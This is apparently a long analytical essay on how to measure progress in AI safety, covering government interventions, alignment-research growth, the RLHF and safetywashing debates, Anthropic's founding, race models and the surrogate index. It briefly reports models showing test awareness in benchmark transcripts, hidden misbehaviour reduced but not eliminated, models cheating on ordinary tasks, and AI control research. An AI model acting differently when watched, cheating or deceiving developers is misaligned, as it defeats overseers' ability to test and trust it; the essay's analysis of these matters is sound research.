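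A government racing other countries on AI might also sign a voluntary accord, since signatories give up very little. It might even delay models that are good at hacking, to protect its own networks or to use the models first. The interventions of 2026 are still somewhat encouraging, because they show that companies will accept a delay when officials ask for one. They are weaker evidence that officials would accept a delay that let a rival country catch up.

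Binding rules are better evidence that a government is paying attention to AI safety if they force companies to do something expensive that they weren't already doing. The best evidence would be a limit on how quickly a country's own companies can make AI more capable, because a government that cared only about winning the AI race would have little reason to impose one. The SAFE AI Act would allow such a limit, but it is still a draft. Even such a limit could do harm if it bound only careful developers.

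The text of a rule can also help show what would have happened without lobbying. This is nearly impossible to estimate for attention in general, because the summer's incidents would have alarmed officials whether or not anyone had lobbied them. A draft of Trump's June order would have given the government 90 days to review new models, but the signed version allowed only 30. Trump had been due to sign the longer version in May and delayed after objections from the industry and from Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The 60-day difference is a rough measure of what the objectors achieved. The change was probably for the worse, although some companies might have refused to wait 90 days in a voluntary scheme.

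## How fast alignment research grows

Laws and audits can only make companies use safety methods that already exist. Funders have therefore spent a lot on growing the field of alignment research, and its growth is one of the easiest successes for them to show.

Claims about how fast alignment research is growing can refer to inputs, such as people, money and computing power, or to outputs, such as papers and tools. It matters more whether other researchers can confirm the findings and whether AI developers use them, because the field could double its staff and its papers without learning anything that makes a catastrophe less likely.

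### People, money and papers

The funding figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and the figures for ten conferences come from Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026). The rest are counts other researchers have published online.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) |
| People in AI policy, advocacy and similar work | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) |
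| Giving by 13 funders | $0.57 billion (2025) | $1.85 billion (expected for 2026) |
| Safety papers at ten AI conferences | 34 (2020) | 1,282 (2025) |
| Safety papers at the three largest machine learning conferences | 9 (2019) | 999 (2026, with one conference still to come) |
| Safety preprints | 351 (2021) | 3,813 (2025) |

The first two rows add up the staff of organisations known for safety work. They omit many academics and Chinese groups, and the compiler had to guess some of the numbers. A researcher at one Californian centre said it had about 18 people in the field, but the count listed 10. Someone at a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics.

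The threefold rise in giving is probably an overestimate. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The 2026 total also includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, plans to spend on catastrophic risks, and some of that may go to risks other than AI. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly concerned donors.

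At the three machine learning conferences, the number of safety papers rose about fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while the number of technical safety researchers doubled. Most of the new authors work outside safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. A funder who takes credit for the growth in papers therefore has to explain how its grants influenced researchers it did not fund.

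Capability research is harder to measure because companies keep much of it private. At Silva's ten conferences, safety papers grew 38-fold in five years and all other papers 2.7-fold. But annual output rose by only about 1,250 safety papers, compared with nearly 12,000 other papers. The comparison looks worse inside companies. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that spending on safety staff looked negligible beside spending on more powerful systems.

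Nobody outside AI companies knows how much computing power their safety researchers get. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power over four years to a new team for aligning superintelligence, but disbanded the team less than a year later. Records of what researchers used would be a much better measure than promises like this.

There is much less evidence on whether findings hold up. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the papers examined. The pilot is too small to describe the whole field, and a larger study is under way. Adoption is easier to see in particular cases. In 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, and used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The method detected test awareness in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark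 transcripts, but in under 1 per cent of real use. This finding is useful because it gives developers a reason to trust their other tests less.

### When money and attention arrive

A database published in 2026 records 323 events in the history of AI safety, from 2005 to June 2026, and sorts them into 18 research directions. Each entry is a single sourced fact, such as a grant, an important paper or the founding of an organisation. The compiler also searched for preprints on 23 overlapping topics to see when researchers took an interest in each.

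Funding and attention rarely grew at the same time. Grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, faster than publications on the subject. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, had no recorded grants of their own before 2024, then received about $97 million, nearly all of it within two years. Most of this money came from new government institutes.

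*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, appears to be the opposite case. It had only about $1 million in recorded grants, but preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. That is 37 times as many as the compiler would expect if each dollar had produced the field's average number of papers. But the $1 million leaves out what AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams and a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. With the Goodfire investment alone included, the number of papers would be slightly lower than expected.

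The delay between funding and papers makes it hard to judge a grant early. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, which the database classifies as funding for *AI control*, research that aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. Redwood did not have a formal research agenda for control until 2023, so judging the grants by the number of control papers in 2022 would have made the money look wasted.

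A research direction can also succeed and stop being a safety topic. In the database, preprints on training with human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because nearly every developer of language models now uses these methods, and most of the added preprints are ordinary AI engineering.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main example of safety work that also made AI more capable. Alignment researchers built it into language models at all three leading companies. At DeepMind, they used it for Sparrow, a chatbot whose development later helped with Gemini. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. According to *What just happened?*, he later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo adds that an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which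 lacked RLHF, gave fairly unhinged answers.

Paul Christiano doubts that ChatGPT needed the method and argues that holding it back would only have made later progress more abrupt. For a similar reason, he would rather transformative AI came from a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one. If companies can afford at most $100 billion, they can scale up a $10 billion run only tenfold, but a $1 billion run a hundredfold.

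Ngo replies that people in AI safety have used this argument to speed up almost everything. They defended faster progress in algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, each time assuming that something else would keep AI from advancing too quickly. If they speed up every input, nothing is left to limit the pace. Chips were the last candidate, but companies have invested heavily in those too, and many safety researchers now think that better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

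Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who defended Christiano's choices, agrees that these arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. They may still partly apply to human feedback, because a developer can add it cheaply to a model that already exists. Without human feedback, companies might have accumulated powerful models that they could suddenly make much more useful.

Marks has a better argument for the research itself. If researchers had started with a more elaborate method and it had worked, they could not have known whether the elaborate part had helped or whether the human ratings alone explained the success. The early research also taught them something about safety. When OpenAI used human feedback to train models to write summaries, its researchers measured how the method breaks down if a model is trained too hard to score well with a learned imitation of a human judge. Eliezer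 Yudkowsky, a severe critic of most alignment research, praised them for looking for this failure before it caused trouble. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo moved slightly towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

The researchers meant human feedback only as a first step. Ngo's strongest argument is that the next step mostly never came, and that companies instead handed more of the supervision to AI. If he is right, the method's benefits for transformative AI are much smaller than its inventors hoped, while it has already boosted chatbots.

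### How a small field can have a large effect on speed

Some researchers doubt that safety work could have sped AI up much, because so few people do it. Suppose there are 1,000 capability researchers and 100 equally talented safety researchers. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress would be at most about 10 per cent faster, and their safety papers should speed it up by much less.

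This is a good argument about typical papers, but it assumes that everyone's work has about the same effect. A single method can matter far more than average if it removes an obstacle that everyone else faces. Human feedback may have been such a method, given how well OpenAI's small model compared with a far larger one. A popular product can also attract investors, who then pay for thousands of capability researchers.

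Work that speeds up AI can still leave the world better prepared. One way to check is to ask how much people know about safety by the time AI reaches a given level. In an invented example, the world gains 100 units of capability and 10 units of safety knowledge a year. A project then adds 5 units of capability and 1 of safety. Without it, AI would have taken another 18 days or so to gain those 5 units, and safety researchers would have learned 0.5 units in that time:

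effect on safety at the same level of capability = 1 − 0.5 = +0.5

The project helps, even though it advances capability five times as much as safety. It would do harm if it added more than 10 units of capability. A researcher who wants to work on capabilities can easily meet this generous standard by overestimating the safety benefit.

Counting papers also gives researchers no credit for choosing not to publish. Jan Kulveit, who works with a Prague group on how AI systems interact, says that in early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning. It published none of them and worked on theory instead. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved. By most measures of growth, the group would have looked more successful if it had published.

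### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers often show progress by reporting that a new model does better on a safety test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of this improvement comes from models becoming more capable. They collected dozens of models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one such test usually do well on the others, so the researchers could combine the results into a single capability score for each model. They then checked how closely scores on each safety test correlated with the capability scores.

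*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's own summary, reports that about half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as a safety advance, which the team called *safetywashing*. They advised researchers to focus on problems that making models larger doesn't solve.

Suppose a company's new model scores 15 points higher than its last one on a test of truthfulness. If other models of similar capability also score 14 points higher than the old one, the company's safety research may account for only 1 point. Users still benefit from a more truthful model, but most of the improvement would have happened without the safety research, so the higher score is poor evidence that a grant for that research did any good.

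Safety research may have caused much of the improvement in safety scores even if those scores correlate strongly with capability. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have trained them with better safety methods, so both scores would rise together. A reply in the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that what matters is how far scores move. If the weakest and strongest models differ by only 3 points on a test and a new safety method adds 20, greater capability can't explain the gain, however strong the correlation.

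Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) later reviewed 210 safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found other significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a few traits explain most of the differences between models, which suggests that another hundred tests might add little information. But some of today's most powerful models differ greatly in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, so capability doesn't fully determine a model's safety.

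### Easier problems and company jobs

The field may also be growing mostly where growth is least useful. In Silva's count, 72 per cent of safety papers are about interpretability, attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 papers, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about AI control, AI systems that deceive their developers, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. In the separate count of three conferences, the share is about 4 per cent. Both figures are probably too low for the field as a whole, since researchers publish much of this work as reports and blog posts. Work on interpretability or training could also help to prevent catastrophe, but a total of 1,282 safety papers in a year doesn't show that most of them tackle the most dangerous problems directly.

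One commenter on *What just happened?* argued that companies will work on obvious problems anyway, because customers and politicians notice them. Solving such a problem early does little good, since the company would have solved it when it had to. The extra years would be more valuable for problems that are hard to see or explain. Another commenter objected that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it, but not obvious enough for the world to wait for a solution. Early work on such a problem could be decisive, because the company might otherwise release its AI before the problem is fully solved.

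New researchers may also choose a topic because respected people work on it. A commenter thought this had happened with AI control, where many junior researchers copied Redwood Research's work without understanding its particular reasons for doing it, and partly wasted their time. Small grants and short training programmes made this worse by pushing people to start experiments within days.

Some of the people the field attracts end up making AI more capable. One of Ngo's commenters guessed that 90 per cent of the relevant staff at Anthropic work on capabilities, and thought that alignment would be further ahead if safety-minded people had refused such jobs. Marks, who works at Anthropic, thinks that speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He would rather people went to independent evaluators, government institutes or companies' safety teams.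 A training programme that reports how many graduates found jobs "in AI safety" should therefore say what those jobs are.

The field's funding is also becoming more closely tied to AI companies. TNW reported an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy, and argued that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth. Even a small part of that sum would transform the field, but its researchers might hesitate to call for measures that would make their donors poorer. Some funders have taken precautions. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. By default, Coefficient Giving donates its shares in AI companies it invests in to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in AI policy.

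### Whether "alignment research" still means anything

Ngo's criticism in *What just happened?* goes beyond human feedback. He thinks the term "alignment research" has lost its meaning because people now use it for almost anything that might indirectly help. One person works on the hard parts of the problem, another builds tools for that work, and a third trains a larger model so that the tools have something to study. All three can call their work alignment research, although the third is doing what a capability researcher would do anyway. Ngo no longer thinks promoting the field broadly is defensible.

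His main current example is the effort to automate alignment research. An AI that can plan experiments and find flaws in arguments about alignment can do the same for capabilities. Marks thinks such overlap is unavoidable, and that scientists who avoid every question relevant to capabilities will do worse science. He sees a plausible plan in which each generation of AI is safe enough to use and helps researchers make the next one safe. Small improvements in today's models would then be very valuable, because every later generation would build on them.

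Ngo objects that nobody can tell how close such a plan is to failing. A company could keep believing the plan was working until an AI took control. This is a serious problem, but it applies to nearly any plan for building powerful AI step by step. Marks could reduce it by saying in advance which results would make him stop.

Ngo also accepts that some research is making real progress. He praises early interpretability research, the mathematical theory of agents, and work that tries to explain surprising behaviour in AI models. Marks is more doubtful about interpretability, and says that many interpretability researchers think their field is full of shoddy work and illusory progress. He would judge a finding by whether it helps with a practical task. Ngo thinks this test favours quick results over deep understanding, which can take decades to prove useful. Two well-informed people can therefore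 disagree about which of the growing number of papers count as progress.

Another researcher told Ngo that the field's benefits outweigh its harms "by a good margin", and that a ban on arguments about indirect effects would rule out too many good projects. Since Ngo doesn't claim to show that the harms are greater, his argument is stronger as a warning about people's reasoning than as an estimate of the field's effect on risk.

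### Evidence that growth is reducing risk

Researchers could settle part of this dispute with experiments. A developer could train two versions of the same model, one with a new safety method and one without, and compare them on tests of safety and capability. If the version with the method is safer but no more capable, the method has improved safety in a way that progress in AI alone would not have. People judging AI safety decisions can rarely observe a counterfactual this directly. Another team should then repeat the comparison on a different company's models.

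The method would also have to keep working as models improve. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that a form of training had cut models' hidden misbehaviour about thirtyfold but had not eliminated it. The result would be much more reassuring if it held for several later generations of models. It would also need to hold in real use, but fewer than 1 per cent of the safety papers in Silva's count draw on evidence from deployed systems.

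Adoption is better evidence when the developer has to give something up. A company that adopts a method because customers like the results would probably have developed something similar anyway. If a company keeps using a monitor that slows its models down, or delays a release because of what an interpretability tool found, the research has changed a decision despite commercial pressure.

To judge a particular grant, a funder would also need to know what the researchers would have done without it. If the grant moves ten people from advertising software to AI control, the field grows by ten. If it moves them from another alignment team, the field does not grow, and the grant may have slowed the research that matters most if their old team was working on a harder problem.

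## Anthropic's founding judged by every measure

Anthropic has hired alignment researchers who might otherwise have worked for OpenAI, a university or a nonprofit, so its staff numbers don't show how much alignment research its founding added. The founding is also hard to judge by the other measures. It probably added a competitor at the frontier, which looks harmful, but that competitor gets better safety grades than its rivals.

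The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group of seven who left OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the group didn't trust OpenAI's leaders with a technology as powerful as AI, and that some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees and had ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.76 trillion.

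### The race to the top

Dario Amodei's case for the company depends on three premises:

1. A company can build AI carefully and still be among the leaders.
2. Its careful practices spread to other companies.
3. The spread of these practices reduces risk by more than the company's own contribution to the race increases it.

Amodei concludes that such a company could lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He therefore accepts the counterfactual as the right test.

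Anthropic has shown that a company with a reputation for safety can succeed commercially. People disagree more about whether it has stayed careful enough, since it has weakened its promise to pause.

Amodei's best evidence for the second premise comes from hiring. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

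This is plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, but less so for slowing down, because a company that falls behind may lose the customers and staff it wants to attract. The hiring effect also depends on skilled people caring about safety, and Nolan's sources say that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

The AI Safety Index gives the second premise some support. Between the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions, the Future of Life Institute raised OpenAI's score by 0.18 and Google DeepMind's by 0.25, but Anthropic's by only 0.02. We would expect rivals to catch up like this if they were copying the leader. However, the institute notes that companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe, so new laws may explain part of the improvement.

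The third premise is the hardest to defend. Amodei admits that although the race to the top works better if Anthropic is the leading company, being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks the company's record supports the strategy anyway, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence of good intentions, but they don't show how much Anthropic's existence sped up the rest of the industry.

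Some people at Anthropic may have a different reason for building powerful AI. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who resigned in September and wrote that the staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they expect no rival to act as responsibly. Amodei rejects this version of the argument. The difference affects how fast the company has to go, because it can set an example without being first.

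### The case against the founding

In 2023, a commenter in an online discussion guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI 3 to 5 months closer over the previous nine months. The commenter based this mainly on the idea that competition from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Hardly anyone else had deployed models as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited.

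The other person in the discussion replied that one more company adds little pressure when many are competing. They also said that, as with ChatGPT's launch, releasing a product earlier needn't bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. For example, if Anthropic made an inevitable wave of investment start four months earlier, and that wave made work go 1.5 times as fast, transformative AI would come only about 1.3 months sooner.

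The same person had worried much more about this kind of speedup in mid-2022 than in 2023, when ChatGPT had already set off the rush. That is a reasonable defence of joining Anthropic in 2023, but a weaker one of founding it in 2021, when a new competitor could still make a large difference.

A 2025 essay described Anthropic's founders as "moderate accelerationists". Its author points out that most of the founders worked on a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. At OpenAI, Amodei also pushed to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, although some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. The author says the essay is not a balanced analysis.

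Much of this evidence concerns the founders' earlier decisions. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, before Anthropic was founded, so the founding can't have caused it. The history still helps show what would have happened otherwise. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would probably have kept building larger models there. Their departure may have slowed OpenAI at first, because it lost some of its most experienced people, and then sped it up, because it had a new rival.

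The most public criticism came the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the Center for AI Safety. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, even though the company has warned that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that suit it. More than 1,000 people have signed, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).

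The signatories include Nate Soares, who supports a complete shutdown, but also a co-founder of xAI and others who build AI. They probably disagree about what Amodei should have done in 2021. Their statement is about how Anthropic behaves, so someone could sign it while believing the world would be in more danger without the company.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed. So did David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers who put Anthropic at the top of the institute's index. Signing is consistent with ranking Anthropic first, because the most careful of nine companies may still not be careful enough. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

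Mowshowitz adds that the difficulty of the safety problem is one of the main factors in whether founding Anthropic did more good than harm. If careful engineering can make powerful AI safe, it matters a lot that a careful company is near the front. If no company's current methods would work, Anthropic's extra care helps little, and any acceleration of AI development it causes leaves less time to find better methods.

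Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic is the safest company. Suppose Anthropic has a 50 per cent chance of building transformative AI first and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, which contributes 5 percentage points of risk. A reckless company with a 10 per cent chance of being first and a 30 per cent chance of then causing a catastrophe contributes only 3. But Anthropic's 5 points are not the amount of risk its founding added, because without Anthropic the reckless company would be more likely to come first.

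### What each measure shows

Each measure gives a fairly clear reading only if we assume something about the world without Anthropic.

| Measure | Likely effect of the founding | Main evidence | Assumed world without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline shift | Transformative AI comes weeks or months sooner | The commenter's guess, and Amodei's admission that a leader speeds up the field | OpenAI has no close rival and waits longer to release its models |
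| Number of frontier developers | One more | Anthropic competes at the frontier | Nobody starts a similar company |
| Safety-consciousness | Higher average | Anthropic's top score in the index | OpenAI and Google DeepMind are exactly as careful as they are now |
| Government attention | More, and slightly sooner | Officials' reaction to Anthropic's models | Other companies alarm officials later |
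| Growth of alignment research | More | Anthropic's safety teams and published methods | Its researchers do less safety work elsewhere, or do it with weaker models |

Some of the assumptions in the last column contradict each other. The timeline reading assumes OpenAI would have behaved differently without a close rival, while the safety reading assumes it would have behaved the same. If OpenAI had waited longer before its releases, it might also have tested its models more thoroughly. Anyone who scores the founding should therefore use the same alternative history for every measure.

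The events of June 2026 give a rough idea of how much government attention depended on Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on 9 June, and *AISN #76* reports that it restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a few weeks later. OpenAI's model would probably have worried officials even if Fable 5 had never existed. But without Anthropic as a competitor, OpenAI might have built it later, and officials might have reacted more slowly without the recent example of Fable 5.

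More attention from officials also isn't always an improvement. Anthropic has called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, which could help bring about a binding limit. But Mowshowitz thought the draft bill the company circulated was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Anthropic's founding helped alignment research, but probably less than it seems. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, so at first the company largely moved existing researchers. It gave them powerful models to study, which they would have lacked at most nonprofits, though not at OpenAI. The 2025 essay argues that any company would have trained its chatbots to behave acceptably, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. That is convincing for everyday safety, but customers put much less pressure on companies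 to find out what happens inside a model.

### Two developers or three

In its latest index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The average for these three leading companies is about 2.32 with Anthropic and 2.145 without it.

average without Anthropic = (2.28 + 2.01) / 2 ≈ 2.15

average with Anthropic = (2.66 + 2.28 + 2.01) / 3 ≈ 2.32

On these figures, the founding raised the average by 0.17 points and the number of developers from two to three. Other assumptions about the world without Anthropic give quite different results.

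| What happens without Anthropic | Developers without it | Average without it | Change due to the founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes its place | 2 | 2.15 | One more developer, average up 0.17 |
| A company as careless as xAI (0.65) takes its place | 3 | 1.65 | Same number, average up 0.67 |
| The founders stay and raise OpenAI's score to 2.66 | 2 | 2.34 | One more developer, average down 0.02 |

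If a careless company would otherwise have taken Anthropic's place, the founding raised the average a great deal without adding a competitor. One person who had been negative about Anthropic's creation later came to think it was a good choice, because they trusted its leaders more than OpenAI's and thought other companies would have kept the race going without it. If the founders could have reformed OpenAI from within, the founding looks slightly bad on both measures. This is probably the least likely of the three histories, since the founders left because they had lost faith in OpenAI's leaders.

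The calculation also leaves out how rivals respond to Anthropic. If competition with Anthropic has lowered each rival's score by more than about 0.17 points, the founding reduced the average even if nobody would have taken its place. A drop of that size would be hard to notice, since Google DeepMind's score rose by more than that in a single year. If Amodei is right about the race to the top, the rivals would have scored lower without Anthropic, and the true improvement is larger than 0.17 points.

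Even a correct average wouldn't show whether the improvement makes up for the extra competitor, because nobody knows how much risk a tenth of a point removes. We need a model of how companies react to each other to make that comparison.

### How far one company's restraint goes

In Gan's model of the race, a third company raises the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent if it races as hard as the others. Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three companies holds back and its rivals choose their own speed.

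| Computing power the restrained company spends on making AI more capable | Each rival's share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if the same limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A limit reduces the risk less than a third as much when one company adopts it alone as when it binds every company. Even if the third company nearly stops, the risk is 57 per cent, higher than the 53 per cent with only two companies.

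Part of that gap comes from Gan's assumption that a newcomer doesn't add to the total danger at a given speed. Each rival therefore counts a smaller share of that danger and takes less care. If each company adds its own danger instead, the model's equations give about 56 per cent for two companies, and adding a third that nearly stops barely changes that figure. On either assumption, restraint by Anthropic alone wouldn't make its founding a good decision.

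The race to the top could do more, because it is supposed to change what rivals do. In Gan's model, if all three companies devoted 25 per cent of their computing power to safety instead of 5, the risk would be 54 per cent, about the same as with two companies devoting 5 per cent each. So if nobody else would have taken Anthropic's place, Anthropic would have to inspire a fivefold increase in safety work across the industry to offset the competition it added. The exact figure depends on Gan's illustrative numbers, but small improvements in rivals' practices may not be enough.

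Rivals don't always slow down when one company does. Let Π be the prize for winning and B the value that each company keeps whether it wins or loses. Gan finds that when all the companies start at the same speed, a little restraint by one of them makes the others slow down only if

$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2).$$

With two companies, the right-hand side is zero, so any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each company keeps, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, rivals respond to one company's restraint by speeding up, because that restraint makes the race more worth winning. Adding a company can therefore make it harder for any company to lead by example, including one that joined for that purpose.

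Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments to go slowly, which they find can help in some circumstances. UChicago Harris explains that if a company can convince its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more cautiously, the rivals should slow down too. They have to believe that the company will keep its word even when doing so is expensive.

Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It paused some training in the summer of 2026 and delayed a large training run in November, but it had already dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The index's reviewers advised it to reverse that change and restore the credibility of its commitments. A competitor that has seen Anthropic abandon one demanding promise has less reason to slow down in response to the next one.

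A rule that binds every company doesn't depend on this kind of trust, and in Gan's model it reduces the risk far more than anything Anthropic can do alone. The net effect of the founding could therefore be positive if it made such a rule much more likely. Amodei has asked for legislation that would limit the speed of development. Anthropic also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and he notes that the White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. That is some evidence that Anthropic can influence the rules, though the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit speed. But without Anthropic, there would be one fewer company to persuade, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have found it easier to agree on a limit.

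## Combining several measures into one index

The founding of Anthropic improved some measures and worsened others, so anyone who wants a single verdict has to combine them. Combining measures can also prevent errors that come from relying on just one. In the earlier example, a decision adds safety research but also makes companies race harder, and someone who counts only the research would conclude that the decision helped when it did harm overall. They would avoid this error if they also measured the race and knew how much each effect matters.

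### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to turn several short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Suppose some schools try smaller classes and want to know, years before the pupils finish, whether more of them will graduate. The method has three steps:

1. Take the records of older pupils, including their maths scores, reading scores and whether they graduated, and work out how the scores predict graduation.
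2. Use that rule to predict each new pupil's chance of graduating, in both the smaller classes and the ordinary ones.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the ordinary classes from the average for the smaller ones.

The rule from the first step is the *surrogate index*. If S stands for the short-term measures, X for facts about people from before the experiment and Y for the outcome, the index is

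$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x] \quad \text{in the older data},$$

and in a randomised experiment the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \text{average } \mu \text{ with the treatment} - \text{average } \mu \text{ without it}.$$

The simplest index multiplies the change in each measure by a weight and adds the results. If each extra point in maths goes with a 2 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance, then classes that raise maths by 3 points and reading by 4 should raise graduation by (3 × 2) + (4 × 1) = 10 percentage points.

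The answer is correct if three assumptions hold:

- **Fair comparison.** The treated and untreated groups differ only by chance, or in ways that X accounts for.
- **Surrogacy.** The short-term measures together meet Prentice's condition, so the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know them.
- **Comparability.** The measures predict the outcome in the same way in the older data as in the new experiment, and the older data cover the full range of values that occur in the experiment.

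Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. For example, a misleading advertisement may get many clicks without selling anything, but also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reveal much of the problem. An extra measure helps only if it captures something the others miss. Even with several measures, nobody can test surrogacy or comparability in the new experiment until its long-term outcomes are known.

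### A job-training programme in California

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for it. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues then set aside the long-term results for Riverside and tried to predict them. They learned the rule from 13,725 people in three other California locations and applied it to the early records from Riverside. The table compares the index with a simpler estimate based on the assumption that the average effect so far will last.

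| Data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of data, the index was very close to the true figure of 6.4. The simpler estimate was nearly double the true figure, because the programme's effect faded. Both had the right sign from the start, so in this case the index improved only the estimate of the effect's size.

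Because the long-term results were available, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable with 18 months of data, but comparability failed because people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early record. The index still did well, probably because a gap like this affects the treated and untreated groups about equally and mostly cancels when we subtract one from the other.

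They also calculated what the 18 months of data could show without each assumption. The effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points without comparability. Both ranges include zero, so even in this favourable case the data alone did not show whether the programme helped or did harm.

### Nine long trials

One success could be luck. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials of treatments such as cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy in poorer countries. The final results came 5 to 20 years after treatment. For each trial, they measured the true long-term effect, then hid the long-term outcomes and tried to recover the effect from earlier surveys. They learned the prediction rule from the trial's own untreated group,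 which made comparability much easier to satisfy than with data from elsewhere.

All five of Bernard and colleagues' prediction methods gave estimates that were too low on average, by about 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's outcomes vary). The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, so the index captured about half of the benefit. They give two likely reasons: the surveys didn't measure some of the ways the treatments helped, and the prediction rules pulled everyone's predicted outcomes towards the average, which made treated and untreated people look more alike.

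Better predictions of individual outcomes did not make the estimated effects more accurate. For example, a rule can predict income well from family background and still miss the effect of a cash grant. The errors seemed larger for complicated programmes and for longer gaps between the early surveys and the final outcome, but neither pattern was statistically significant. Adding data about participants from before the trial slightly increased the average error.

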